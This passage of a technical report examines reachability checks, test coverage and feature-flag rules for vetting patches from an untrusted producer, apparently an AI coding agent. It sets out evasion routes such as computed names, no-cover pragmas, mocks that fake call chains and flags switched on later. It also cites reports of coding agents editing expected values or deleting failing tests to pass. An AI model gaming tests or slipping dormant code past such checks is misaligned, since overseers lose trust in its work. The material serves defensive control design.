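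A ready-made list of callbacks may not help much. EdgeMiner analyses the Android framework itself to find callbacks and listed 19,510 potential ones, but only 379 of the 1,082,265 executed methods were on the list. This count excludes the methods that those 379 go on to call, but it is still very low. EdgeMiner doesn't cover callbacks from other frameworks, such as Flutter.

Samhi and colleagues also tried the 13 tools on Scylla, Android malware that uses the system's job scheduler to start its harmful code. Only four could trace a path to the point where that code starts. Missing this path is dangerous in a malware scanner because the scanner overlooks the harmful code. A reachability check that missed the path would reject the code.

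#### Disagreement between tools

Zhong and colleagues looked for errors without running the programs. They compared pairs of analyses in which one's edges should always be a subset of the other's. For example, if rapid type analysis has an edge that class hierarchy analysis lacks, at least one of the graphs is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

They applied this to Soot, SootUp (its successor), WALA and Doop, using a benchmark of more than 125 small Java programs. They measured the similarity of two graphs as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. When Soot and WALA both ran rapid type analysis, their graphs were only about 21% similar. Across the study, code that initialises classes accounted for about 45% of the inconsistencies, lambdas and related features for about 30%, and reflection for about 15%.

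Some of these differences come from choices about what to include rather than from errors. Doop models much of Java's internal machinery and typically produced about 15,000 edges for a program, compared with about 150 for Soot or WALA. The small test programs also concentrate on difficult features. But the results create a problem for a check that uses a generous and a strict graph, because it assumes that the generous graph contains every edge in the strict one. In SootUp, rapid type analysis resolved lambda calls that class hierarchy analysis missed. The checker should therefore add the strict graph's edges to the generous graph, so that no function is reachable only in the strict one.

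#### Python and JavaScript

Helm and colleagues report that PyCG, a tool that builds call graphs for Python, passed 103 of 112 small tests (92%) but had a recall of only 70% on five real applications. Each small test exercises one language feature, while a real application may repeatedly use features that PyCG can't handle, so scores on small tests are a poor basis for choosing a checker.

For JavaScript, *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) lists reflective calls, built-in library methods, code in strings, and functions that run when a program reads or sets a property as causes of missed calls. A line such as `order.total = 5` may therefore call a function, although it looks like a plain assignment. With the best pair of analysers, an average of 17.5% of the functions that Lacuna reported as unused were in use, which gives some idea of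 the effect of missed calls.

To see what such figures could mean for a patch check, take the earlier example of 1,000 new functions, of which 990 are in use. If the check missed functions at the same rate as the tools missed recorded behaviour, it would wrongly refuse:

| Source of the figure | Share missed | False alarms among 990 functions in use |
|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, with support for dynamic features | 6.5% | 64 |
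| Sui and colleagues, overall median | 11.6% | 115 |
| PyCG on real Python applications | 30% | 297 |
| Samhi and colleagues, Android average | 61% | 604 |

These figures are only rough illustrations, because a function with several callers can stay reachable after losing one edge, while losing a single edge near an entry point can disconnect hundreds of functions. But even the figure in the first row is about twice the 31 false alarms that Dead Code Finder's accuracy implied.

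### Explaining each missed call

An average recall figure doesn't tell a producer why the check refused a particular function. CGRizz, the system that Rafieian and colleagues built, tries to explain individual missed calls in Java programs. It works like this:

1. It runs a program, records its calls and removes those that the static graph already contains. The rest are calls that the tool missed.
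2. An AI agent reads the program and the tool's own source code. It suggests which pattern in the program caused the miss and where in the tool the failure occurs.
3. Other agents write a small program that should reproduce the miss, code that detects the pattern as a program runs, and a warning at the suspect place in the tool.
4. CGRizz runs all three. If they agree, it accepts the explanation. If they don't, it sends the agents back to try again, up to a fixed limit.
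5. It reruns the detection code on other programs and groups any missed calls that show the same pattern.

Finally, CGRizz merges the warnings into one version of the tool. A user can run this version on a new program to see where the graph may be incomplete, without recording any calls.

The checks in step 4 catch mistakes. When WALA missed a call on a list in one program, the agent first blamed reflection, because the program had used it to create the object holding the list. The detection code didn't support this explanation. The agent then attributed the miss to the program storing data in a `ConcurrentHashMap`, a common Java data structure. WALA's default algorithm has no model of maps, so it can't track anything a program puts in one. This is ordinary code that an honest producer could easily write.

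Tests of CGRizz on WALA, OPAL and Soot used small test programs and real applications. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took an average of 30 minutes to analyse each call.

| Tool | Missed calls | Explained directly | Grouped with an explained call | Not explained | Share of missed calls that warnings covered in held-out programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALA | 259 | 38 | 196 | 25 | 74.0% |
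| OPAL | 541 | 44 | 463 | 34 | 92.3% |
| Soot | 659 | 69 | 568 | 22 | 82.2% |
| Total | 1,459 | 151 | 1,227 | 81 | – |

The researchers checked all 151 direct explanations by hand and judged every one correct, although they were assessing their own system. The groups are less reliable. When CGRizz analysed 100 grouped calls again from scratch, 86 had the same cause as the rest of their group and 14 belonged in different existing groups.

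For the last column, the researchers repeatedly trained CGRizz on 80% of the programs and tested it on the remaining 20%. They counted a missed call as covered if its group included a call from a training program, rather than rerunning the tools each time. WALA's figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across test sets, so its average isn't very informative. The researchers also ran the finished tools on eight new programs, where the warnings covered 5 of 6 causes for WALA, 9 of 11 for OPAL and 9 of 12 for Soot.

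The warnings have to come from real software, because causes taken only from the small test programs matched just 2.9% of the missed calls in real applications.

Nobody knows how often the warnings are wrong, which is the main gap in the evidence for a patch check. Rafieian and colleagues deliberately didn't report this, because a warning with no recorded missed call may still point to a missed call that no run made. But they found that some warnings were too general and could be triggered for unrelated reasons. If most patches trigger a warning, reviewers will learn little from it.

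CGRizz was also limited to calls within the application's own code. It left out calls from Java's standard library and most of those that the Java virtual machine makes on its own, which Sui and colleagues had identified as a main source of misses. The coverage of 74% to 92% applies only to the kinds of missed call that CGRizz looked for.

The researchers sent twelve reports to the tools' developers, who found some of the explanations useful. Soot's maintainers confirmed four of the five they received and fixed three of those problems, including the handling of proxies. WALA's maintainers confirmed two of five and said that another described a deliberate trade-off. OPAL's maintainers confirmed one of two, a problem they had already fixed in a newer version.

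#### Rewriting the program

The alternative to fixing the tool is to change the program. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent the reports on 47 missed calls in real applications and asked it to remove the code pattern that caused each one without changing what the program did. A separate agent wrote tests for the affected code. In 30 cases (64%), the program passed the tests and the tool no longer missed the call. In the other 17, the program needed a library function that the agent couldn't safely replace, or its behaviour depended on information available only at run time.

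The program opened a network connection through a standard Java method that chooses the connection's class by a computed name. The agent changed the program to create an object of the right class explicitly, which let Soot detect 31 calls it had missed.

In another case, a program looped over all the message types in a list that Java generated automatically, and OPAL couldn't determine what the list contained. The agent listed the types explicitly in the code, which fixed four missed calls. But if a developer later adds a message type and forgets to update the list, the loop will skip it. The tests could hardly catch this, because the new type doesn't exist yet.

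The experiment is encouraging for reachability checks because an AI model whose patch is refused can often rewrite it so that static analysis detects the call, with little extra work for reviewers. The project can then keep its checker strict, at least for new code, and leave the producer to resolve any uncertainty about whether the code is called.

### What a check can do about unresolved calls

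The patch check still needs a policy for calls that the tool can't resolve. The options differ in how many used functions they reject and how many unused ones they accept.

| Response | Functions in use that the check refuses | Unused functions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid computed names in new code | More at first, until producers rewrite their patches | None because of the ban |
| Require a declaration | Only those that nobody has declared | Any with a false declaration that an approver accepts |
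| Restrict names to a fixed list | Few, once the function is on the list | Functions on the list that no request ever selects |
| Warn where the graph is incomplete | The same number, but some go to a person for review | Any that the reviewer wrongly accepts |
| Assume that every matching function may run | Very few | Every unused function with a matching name |

A rule **forbidding computed names** is simple to state. In Python, it could require the name in every new `getattr` call to be a literal string. An untrusted producer would look for ways around this, such as using `globals()[name]`, or assigning `g = getattr` and then calling `g`. The rule should therefore list the permitted forms and refuse any other use of these functions. It won't help with dynamic calls already in the program, and some patches, such as one that adds a plugin system, need a computed name. Landman and colleagues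 also suggest ways for Java developers to write reflection that tools can analyse more easily, so a project needn't ban all of it.

**A declaration** suits those patches. The producer names the call site and the function it runs, as in the edge from `issue_refund` to `refund_hook`. The checker can confirm that the site is reachable, that it contains a call the tool couldn't resolve, and that nothing in the code rules out the named function. It can't confirm that the call will ever happen. An existing line such as `getattr(refunds, request_value)` would let a declaration for any function in `refunds` pass these checks, so someone other than the producer has to approve each declaration.

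**A fixed list** turns the hidden call into an ordinary one:

```
HOOKS = {"refund": refund_hook, "void": void_hook}
HOOKS[order.kind](order)
```

The program can still choose a function at run time, but only from the list. Every function's name is in the source, so any reasonable analyser can find the possible calls. More importantly, nobody can make this code call a new function without editing the list, which a reviewer will see in the patch. As with `FORMATS`, a dormant function can still be on the list under a key that nobody uses, but a reviewer can at least ask what sends that key.

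Warnings about unresolved calls help sort refusals, though they don't determine the outcome on their own. If a new function is unreachable and no unresolved call in the program could plausibly run it, the check can refuse it outright. If there is an unresolved `getattr` on the module that contains the function, the function may well be in use, and a person should review the refusal. This works badly in a program with a reachable `eval` on an unknown string, because that call could run anything.

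Compilers assume that a dynamic call can reach every function whose name matches, which is the worst choice for a security check. If the code looks up a function with `getattr(refunds, order.kind + "_hook")`, a producer could name a dormant function `purge_hook` and it would pass the check.

A project that changes an analysis setting to make its patch check stricter could accidentally make it more lenient. Zhong and colleagues turned on a WALA setting called object sensitivity, which is supposed to make the analysis more precise by keeping different objects apart. It also activated code that guesses the targets of reflective calls from the available classes. The new call graphs were only 39.1% similar to the old ones on average, and the researchers counted 516 violations of the rule that a more precise analysis shouldn't add edges. Before adopting a new setting or tool version, a project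 should compare the old and new graphs on its own code and inspect the added edges.

A fixed list seems the best default for new code from an untrusted producer. Declarations can cover the few cases where a list won't work, and warnings can help the people who review refusals. The invoicing service could adopt this by replacing `load_hooks` with a list in the source. Its operators could still use the configuration file to choose among the listed hooks, but they would need a patch to add another.

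## Accepting tests and run records as evidence of use

A checker can use a fixed list or a declaration to find hidden calls that could happen, and a recorded run of the program to find calls that did. If a recorded run of the invoicing service executes `refund_hook`, the function can run, even if the call graph has no edge to it. A run record includes only calls that happened, though it may omit others.

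A run record covers only the inputs that somebody tried, so it cannot show that a function never runs. A call graph can, because it covers all inputs, but only if it has no missing edges.

Where the run started also matters. If a unit test calls `export_csv` directly, the record shows that the function works, but the service may still have no way to call it. A path in the graph does start at an entry point, but real runs may never follow it. For example, an entry in `FORMATS` may be under a key that no request sends.

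The formal rule represents this evidence with T, the set of items that an accepted test covers. If the project accepts every test, a producer can put any function in T by writing a test that covers it.

### Patch coverage

Coverage is the share of a program's lines that execute while its tests run. *Change And Cover* (2026) defines patch coverage as |C| / |E|, where E is the set of executable lines that the patch adds or changes outside test files, and C is the subset that the existing tests execute.

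A checker should measure this twice, to separate the producer's tests from everyone else's. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, did so for patches by AI agents:

1. They applied the whole patch and ran the project's full test suite with a coverage tool, which records the lines that execute.
2. They undid the patch's changes to test files, kept the rest, and ran the suite again.
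3. They subtracted the second figure from the first to get the coverage that only the agent's tests provide.

Suppose the six functions in the invoicing patch have 80 executable lines between them:

| New function | Executable lines | Lines that the older tests run | Lines that all the tests run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_line` | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| `export_csv` | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| The other four | 36 | 0 | 0 |
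| Total | 80 | 16 (20%) | 40 (50%) |

The producer's test for `export_csv` raises patch coverage from 20% to 50% without connecting anything to the service. An older test reaches `parse_line` by sending an invoice through the request handler, which is good evidence of use. But four lines of `parse_line` never ran. They could be ordinary error handling, or a dormant branch that a rule about whole functions would miss. A checker should therefore report coverage for each function and list the lines that didn't run. If it only set a minimum for the whole patch, a producer could hide a small dormant function among a lot of well-tested code.

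Recording coverage is practical even for very large projects. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that Google was computing coverage daily for a billion lines of code in seven languages and using the results during code review.

Existing tests execute a much smaller share of the code agents write in Python than in Java. Dipongkor and colleagues measured coverage for 213 merged Java patches and 1,664 merged Python patches. Tests that the agents hadn't written or changed executed 61.5% of the new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python patches, these tests executed none of the new lines. A project that accepted only existing tests as evidence of use would have none for most of these Python patches.

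The agents' own tests often don't increase coverage of the new code. Among patches that changed both code and tests, the agents' test changes increased coverage in 35.9% of the Java patches and 22.5% of the Python ones. Some of the others couldn't increase it because existing tests already ran every new line. But in about three-quarters of the Python patches that showed no improvement, the agent had added tests that ran no more of its new code than existing tests did. A rule that a patch must include tests would have accepted these patches, so the checker has to measure what the tests execute.

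A producer can also distort the measurement. Python's usual coverage tool leaves out any function marked with the comment `# pragma: no cover`, so adding that comment raises the percentage. Python also executes a function's `def` line when it loads the file, so that line can count as covered even if nothing calls the function. The checker should ignore these comments in new code and count only lines in the function's body. It should also run the tests itself and store the results where the tested code can't write to them.

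### Which tests should count

A producer who starts with a function can always write a test that runs it, so `ledger_v2` could have a hundred careful tests and still have no caller outside them. The tests would show that the function runs, and perhaps that it works, but not that the program needs it.

A test based on an independent requirement checks for something that somebody wants. For example, a company's accountants ask for their invoices as a spreadsheet. A maintainer writes a test that requests the spreadsheet from the service and compares it with a correct one. The test fails until a function produces the file and a handler calls that function. For the same reason, aircraft software teams count only tests based on requirements.

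Three conditions separate the two kinds of test.

**Somebody other than the producer wrote the test.** A project shouldn't rely on a patch's description or commit history to establish who wrote the test. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) studied 114,134 Java patches in *Testing with Coding Agents* and had to identify agents' involvement from traces such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. They therefore describe the remaining patches as primarily, not exclusively, human work. A dishonest producer could leave out those traces. It is safer to keep the tests that count in a directory the producer can't change.

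This also stops the producer from weakening an existing test. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier reports of coding agents that made failing tests pass by editing the expected values or deleting the tests. In their own data, agent-supported patches removed all explicit checks from 0.79% of the test methods they modified, compared with 0.49% in the human group. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless cases where a developer moved the checks into a helper function.

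**The test enters through a real entry point.** *TestPrism* (2026) uses a related measure called entry coverage, which is the share of executable lines in the program's entry points that the tests under evaluation run. It identifies those entry points from separate, trusted tests, and a patch check should do the same. But a test could run every line of a request handler without reaching the new function, so the checker should also record the call stack when the new function first runs and confirm that the calls lead from an approved entry point.

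A producer can also use a test to fake this chain. Programmers often replace part of a program with a stand-in, called a mock, so that a test doesn't need a real database or network. A producer could mock a function that the handler calls and have the mock call `ledger_v2`, which would create a chain that exists only during the test. The checker should reject any chain that passes through code that the test supplied and run the service with the project's released configuration.

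**The test fails when the function is broken.** Consider this test:

```
def test_export():
    assert export_csv(SAMPLE_INVOICES) is not None
```

A test may run every line of `export_csv` and still pass if the function returns an empty file. The checker can detect this with mutation testing, which means breaking the function on purpose, for example by deleting the line that writes the invoices, and running the test again to see whether it fails. Making the function raise an error is too crude, because almost any test that runs the function would then fail.

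Some tests run code without explicitly checking the result, so they can fail only if the code throws an exception. Milanese and colleagues found no explicit check in 6.4% of the test methods in agent-supported patches and 10.6% of those in human-authored patches. The true shares are probably lower, because the researchers didn't count checks inside helper functions, which the human-written tests called somewhat more often.

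The result for `export_csv` depends on which test the patch comes with:

| Test | What it shows | Result for `export_csv` |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's test calls the function directly | The function runs | Refuse |
| The maintainer's test calls the function directly | Somebody wants the function, but the service can't run it | Refuse until a handler calls it |
| The producer's test requests a spreadsheet through an approved handler | The service can run the function | Accept the recorded chain of calls as a certificate |
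| The maintainer's test requests a spreadsheet through an approved handler | The service can run the function, and somebody wants it | Accept |

The check should refuse `export_csv` in the patch as submitted, because the producer wrote the test and the test calls the function directly. If the accountants' request is genuine, the producer can easily fix this by adding the code that offers the spreadsheet to users. This check is stricter than the aircraft rule, which would accept a direct test derived from a requirement. For a published library, a direct test written by someone other than the producer is enough if the function is on the approved list, because outside users will also call it directly.

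A test that enters through an approved entry point is most useful when the call graph is missing an edge. Of the functions in the last two rows of the table, a good call graph would already show that `export_csv` is reachable, but it may not show that `refund_hook` is. A test that issues a refund through the service, with the released configuration file, shows that `refund_hook` is reachable, so no declaration is needed.

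### Code that only its tests keep alive

Google had to decide how to treat such code when it built Sensenmann, a tool for deleting unused build targets. When someone runs an internal program at Google, a log records the time and the program's identity. Sensenmann uses this log to mark recently used programs as alive, along with every library they depend on, and proposes deleting the rest. In Norman's example, nobody has used a program for over a year. Sensenmann would delete it and the one library that only it needs, but keep a second library that it shares with an active program.

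Tests make run records less reliable as evidence of use, because Google's testing system automatically runs every test, including tests of libraries that no program uses. If a test run counted as use, Sensenmann, Google's system for deleting dead code, could delete only untested code. Developers who test their code carefully would then end up with the most dead code.

Sensenmann keeps or deletes each test together with the library it tests. The test already depends on the library, and Sensenmann adds a dependency in the other direction, so the two form a loop. It finds such loops with an algorithm by Robert Tarjan and keeps each one only if something live outside the loop depends on it. `export_csv` and its test would form a loop with no connection to the rest of the service, much like `tax_table` and `tax_row`.

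It can be hard to tell which library a test belongs to. Norman gives the example of a test that compresses data and then decompresses it, and is meant to test both of the libraries it uses. Another example is a test of a web server that uses a library for encoding web addresses only for support. The graph looks the same in both cases. Where a naming convention doesn't settle the matter, Sensenmann picks the library whose name is most similar to the test's, and Google encourages engineers to mark libraries that exist only to support tests. Sensenmann also has a list of code it must leave alone, such as examples and programs that run where Google can't log them.

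These methods work well enough for Google to submit more than 1,000 deletions a week, but they depend on names and labels that an untrusted producer could choose. A patch check can avoid the matching problem by ignoring calls from tests when it builds the graph. Functions that only tests need can go in the test directories, as long as the project leaves those out of the program it releases.

### Recording reflective calls

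A run record can also fill gaps in a call graph. TamiFlex does this for Java programs that use reflection. Bodden, Sewe and colleagues (2010), in *Taming Reflection (Extended Version)*, describe how it works:

1. A component called the Play-out Agent runs inside the program. Whenever the program makes a reflective call, the agent logs the place in the code and the class or method that the call used. It also saves every class that the program loads, including any that the program generates as it runs.
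2. The user repeats this with different inputs until no new entries appear.
3. Soot reads the log while it builds the call graph. At each reflective call, it draws an edge to every target in the log for that place.

Without the log, Soot ignored reflective method calls, because assuming they could run any method would have made the graph useless. *TamiFlex 1.1 released* (2010) later introduced a component that writes the logged calls into the program as ordinary Java calls, so almost any other analysis tool can find them too.

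Bodden and colleagues tested the system on the 14 programs of DaCapo, a standard collection of Java benchmarks. For 12 of them, they also recorded every call and confirmed that the new graphs contained them all. This recording slowed the programs by a factor of 124 to 8,587, so the other two hit time limits and couldn't be compared. TamiFlex itself usually added less than 10% to the running time.

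For 11 of the 14 programs, nine more runs with the same input added no new log entries. The other three use several threads, so events can happen in a different order each time. Changing the input had a larger effect for some programs. The Eclipse benchmark produced 387 entries with its small input and 593 with the default one.

The log covers only the runs that somebody recorded, which is a particular problem for new code. If a patch adds a reflective call that no recorded run has reached, the log has no entry for it, and Soot draws no edges from it. Soot can insert a guard that stops the program or prints a warning if execution reaches that call. But the guard doesn't cover a call that is already in the log and later gets a new target. Suppose a Java version of the service looked up its hooks by name, and the log contained only `refund_hook` for that call. A later request for `purge_hook`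 would go through without a warning.

For a patch check, a recorded call is good evidence that an edge belongs in the strict graph. The producer should submit the input that triggers the call, not the log, which is easy to forge. The project can then repeat the run and make its own record. A run with several threads may need a few attempts to reproduce the call.

### Records from production

Production records are the best evidence that code is live because they show what real users do, while tests and benchmarks use inputs that developers chose.

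SCARF, Meta's clean-up system, adds data from operational logs, such as which web addresses receive requests, to its dependency graph. Meta gives the example of a table that links the address `/photos/` to the code that displays photos. The code is reachable because a request for that address would run it. If the logs show no such requests in production, SCARF can remove the table entry and then the code. The same kind of record could reveal a dormant function in the invoicing service's `FORMATS` table.

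SCARF has deleted more than 100 million lines of code in over 370,000 changes. Both that account and Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) describe this total as five years of work, although the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reads as if it all happened in one year.

SCARF's records also have gaps. When engineers reject a proposed deletion, the cause is usually a dynamic use that the graph didn't include, and some wrong deletions have reached production. As a precaution, SCARF also searches the company's code for the item's name as text and keeps the item if it finds a match. That makes sense for deletion, but a patch check shouldn't copy it, because a producer could get a dormant function through the check by mentioning its name in a string.

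Eder, Junker and colleagues (2012), in *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, measured production use of individual methods. They followed 19 versions of a C# web application over more than two years. The insurance company Munich Re used the application to predict damage, and it had about 150 expert users in more than ten countries. Each time the system started, a profiler placed a hook in every method and removed it after the method's first call. The system restarted daily, so the profiler recorded whether each method had run that day, with very little effect on speed.

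Developers renamed, moved and edited methods between versions, so the researchers matched each method to its successor by name, parameters, content and location. This gave them 25,390 method histories. In 6,369 of these, or 25%, the method never ran. That figure excludes unit tests and batch jobs that didn't run in production, which would have raised it.

The researchers asked a developer about 27 methods that had never run but that somebody had modified. The system still needed 14 of them, nine were unnecessary, and four no longer existed by the time of the interview. The developers' main reasons for maintaining unused code were exception handling, interfaces that the language required them to implement in full, future plans and testing. In this small sample, a rule that deleted every method without a run record would have removed needed code in about half the cases. The sample left out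 unused methods that nobody had modified, so the share may be different for them.

Some of the methods were unused by mistake. One was supposed to validate data before the system stored it, but nothing called it, so users could enter inconsistent data. Another business function was not connected to the user interface. A reachability check on the original patches might have caught both mistakes.

### New functions and rare events

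Production records can't help a project decide whether to accept a function that a patch adds. The function runs in production only after the project has accepted and released it, so its record is empty when the project decides, whether the function is essential or dormant. If the patch also adds the web address that leads to the function, the logs for that address are empty too.

But the records can show whether the older code in a call chain is used. `parse_line` has no history, but the handler that calls it may receive thousands of requests a day. If a producer connected `ledger_v2` to an old import page that nobody had visited for over a year, the function would be reachable but still dormant. The checker could look up the entry point of each chain and send the patch to a person if production logs show no recent use.

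Even for older code, the answer depends on how long the project has been recording. The table gives the chance that a record misses a function completely. The last row assumes that failures happen at random, once every five years on average, so the chance that a record covering t years contains none is e^(−t/5).

| Function in the invoicing service | 90 days of records | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
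| Month-end report | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Year-end tax summary | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery after a database failure | 95% | 82% | 67% |

A year of records is enough for the tax summary if they have no gaps. Eder and colleagues lost data for two periods because of technical errors. A gap like that at the end of December would hide a year-end job. No practical recording period is long enough for emergency code.

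Tests by agents are also weakest for error-handling code. Among the new lines inside error-handling blocks that Dipongkor and colleagues examined, 81.0% in Python and 86.0% in Java never ran under any test, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. The best evidence for such code is a test that causes the failure on purpose. For example, a maintainer could cut the database connection while the service is handling a request and check that the recovery function runs and restores the data. If nobody can safely cause the failure, the function needs an exemption.

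## Checking new flags and new permissions

Two items in the invoicing patch, the `fast_sync` flag and the permission to delete files, aren't functions, and the rule for functions doesn't carry over to either of them. Suppose the patch adds the flag to a function that a scheduled job already calls:

```
def sync_accounts(accounts):
    if flags.get("fast_sync"):
        send(accounts)
    else:
        for account in accounts:
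            send([account])
```

Every line here is reachable, because the job leads to `sync_accounts` and the call graph doesn't account for flag values. But `fast_sync` is off by default, so the first call to `send` runs only if somebody turns the flag on.

When a program tries to perform an operation, such as deleting a file, the operating system or cloud platform checks whether the program has permission for it. A permission has no caller, so it is in use only if the program performs an operation that needs it.

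### Three conditions for a new flag

A project should accept a new flag only if some code reads it, somebody can set it, and there is a planned date for switching it on or removing it.

A flag's **reader** is reachable code that behaves differently depending on the flag. Searching for the flag's name is an unreliable way to find it. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how DoorDash spreads each flag over three files. One file defines the name, a second contains a wrapper function that fetches the value, and a third calls the wrapper and branches on the value. If nothing calls the wrapper, a search still finds the name in two files, although the flag has no effect. The checker has to follow the value from the name, through any wrappers, to a condition in a reachable function.

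Computed flag names cause the same problem as computed function names. If the code reads `flags.get("fast_" + task)`, the checker finds no reader for `fast_sync` and may reject a flag that is in use. If the checker accepts any flag whose name starts with `fast_`, a producer can get an unused flag accepted by giving it that prefix. A fixed list of flag names in the source avoids both errors.

A flag's value often comes from outside the code. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) explains that Uber's mobile apps get their flags' values from a server when they start. The checker should confirm that the flag exists in the system that supplies its value, and look up which people and programs may change it there. The producer should not be among them. Otherwise it could get the code accepted with the flag off and then turn the flag on without a patch, as Epic did with Fortnite.

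**The date** matters because developers forget about flags. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, developers write a removal version into some flag definitions. In a comment on one definition, they note that the feature became final in version 1.33 and that the flag should be removed in 1.36. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted flag additions and removals in Kubernetes and in GitLab, a software development platform. Flags in both projects are meant to be temporary, but developers added about 35% more flags than they removed in Kubernetes and 13% more in GitLab. The counts include some flags that developers had only reformatted or reordered, but the number of active flags also grew, to 155 in Kubernetes and 403 in GitLab by August 2025.

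The date should be in a form that the checker can read, because a comment can't enforce it. How far ahead to set it depends on the project. Among flags that developers eventually removed, half lasted more than 734 days in Kubernetes and more than 185 days in GitLab. A flag that operators want to keep as an emergency off switch can have a review date instead.

The record for `fast_sync` might look like this:

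```
fast_sync:
  default: off
  allowed: [on, off]
  set_by: operations team
  switch_on_by: 2026-12-01
  remove_by: 2027-03-01
```

The invoicing patch has no such record. Code reads its flag, but nobody is assigned to set the flag and there is no date, so it fails the check. The producer can fix this easily if the operations team wants faster synchronisation and agrees to the dates. If nobody wants it, the producer should remove the flag and the branch it controls.

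### Whether to test both settings

Tests usually run with flags at their defaults. If they do here, no test would execute the new branch of `sync_accounts` before it ran on real accounts. The off setting also needs tests, because operators will switch back to it if the new branch fails. At Uber, a developer can mark a test with the flag setting it needs.

Testing every combination of flags is impossible in a large program. GitLab's 403 on/off flags, for example, have 2^403 combinations. Testing each flag in both settings, with the others as they are in production, takes only 404 runs, and a patch that adds one flag needs two. This method misses faults that appear only when two flags are on together. GitLab has 81,003 pairs of flags, so a project could limit pair testing to flags that the same function reads.

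Some flags hold text or numbers. Of 50 DoorDash flags that Chandratre and Datar studied, 41 were on/off, six held text and three held whole numbers. A producer could add a branch that runs only when a text flag has a particular value that no test supplies. The record should therefore list the allowed values, the tests should cover each one, and the program should reject anything else.

A passing test with `fast_sync` on shows that the branch works, but not that anyone will use it, so the flag still needs a setter and a date for turning it on. The project also has to keep running the tests with the flag on and off for as long as the flag exists. Barik and colleagues list this effort among the burdens of obsolete flags, but skipping it can do far more harm.

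### Knight Capital's reused flag

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a reused flag activated code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The following sequence comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

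1. Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It had a feature called Power Peg, which a flag turned on. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was full.
2. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code in the router.
3. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop.
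4. In 2012, Knight wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag.
5. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.
6. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag on. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges however many shares it had already traded.

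In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01, with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

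A reachability rule for functions would not have caught Power Peg. The router still checked its flag and somebody could set it, so the code was still "present and callable", as the order describes it. But a removal date in 2003 would have prompted Knight to delete the code, and regular tests with the flag on would probably have exposed the missing counter in 2005.

The 2012 change might have passed even a good check, because it removed Power Peg from the source, although the old code survived on the eighth server. If the change had used a new flag name, that server would probably have ignored the flag and handled the orders some other way. A project should therefore keep a permanent list of retired flag names and refuse any patch that reuses one. This takes almost no effort, and it works even when the code on the running machines differs from the repository.

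### Removing stale flags

Uber built a tool, Piranha, to delete flags that had served their purpose. Barik and colleagues describe the process:

1. Every week, Uber's flag system lists flags that nobody has changed for some period, such as eight weeks.
2. Piranha receives each flag's name, its owner and the setting to keep.
3. It replaces each reading of the flag with that setting and simplifies the code. If the setting is on, an `if` statement shrinks to the branch that runs when the flag is on.
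4. It does the same for conditions that get the value through a variable or a simple wrapper.
5. It deletes tests of the discarded setting and sends the change to the flag's author for review.

Uber had removed around 2,000 flags this way by March 2020. InfoQ (2020) reports that 99.41% of the changes in Objective-C passed Uber's automated tests, compared with 71.46% in Java. *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version for more languages, which deleted 210,000 lines of dead code.

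Uber's engineers chose not to have Piranha compute everything that becomes unreachable when a flag is removed, because an exact answer is often impractical. Piranha can therefore delete a branch and leave behind a function that only that branch called. That function is then dormant code with no flag to mark it. Comparing the reachable functions before and after a patch would find it.

DoorDash needed a different approach because tools that match patterns in the code can't handle its three-file arrangement. It has more than 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026, and it adds about 2,300 a month. Chandratre and Datar built a system of AI agents to remove the stale ones. Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 as submitted and 14 after small revisions, at an average cost of $4.79 per flag. In the other five, the agent missed one or two links in a long chain of calls, and an engineer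 had to finish the removal. The researchers observed no bugs from the 50 changes, but they were assessing their own system at a single company.

Removing a flag can also switch code on. A producer could submit a patch described as a cleanup of `fast_sync` that keeps the on branch, which would permanently activate the dormant code. The source code doesn't show which branch to keep, because the default in the code may differ from the value in production. DoorDash's agents look up the production value, and an engineer confirms it before the agents edit anything. A patch check should also compare the branch the patch keeps with the production value, and treat any mismatch as a patch that turns the flag on.

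The definitions of "stale" can also be evaded. At DoorDash a flag must have gone unmodified for 90 days, and *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) defines staleness at Google as a value that hasn't changed for a long time. Someone could keep an idle flag from becoming stale by making a trivial edit at DoorDash or briefly changing the value at Google. A removal date in the flag's record can't be changed without someone's approval.

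### Matching permissions to operations

To check permissions, a project needs a map from operations to the permissions they require. Let M(o) be the permissions that operation o needs, N the union of M(o) over all operations in reachable functions, and P the permissions that the program requests. Then P minus N contains the unused permissions, and N minus P contains the missing ones. For the invoicing service, part of the map could be:

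| Operation in the code | Permission it needs |
|---|---|
| `open(path)` | Read files |
| `open(path, "w")` | Write files |
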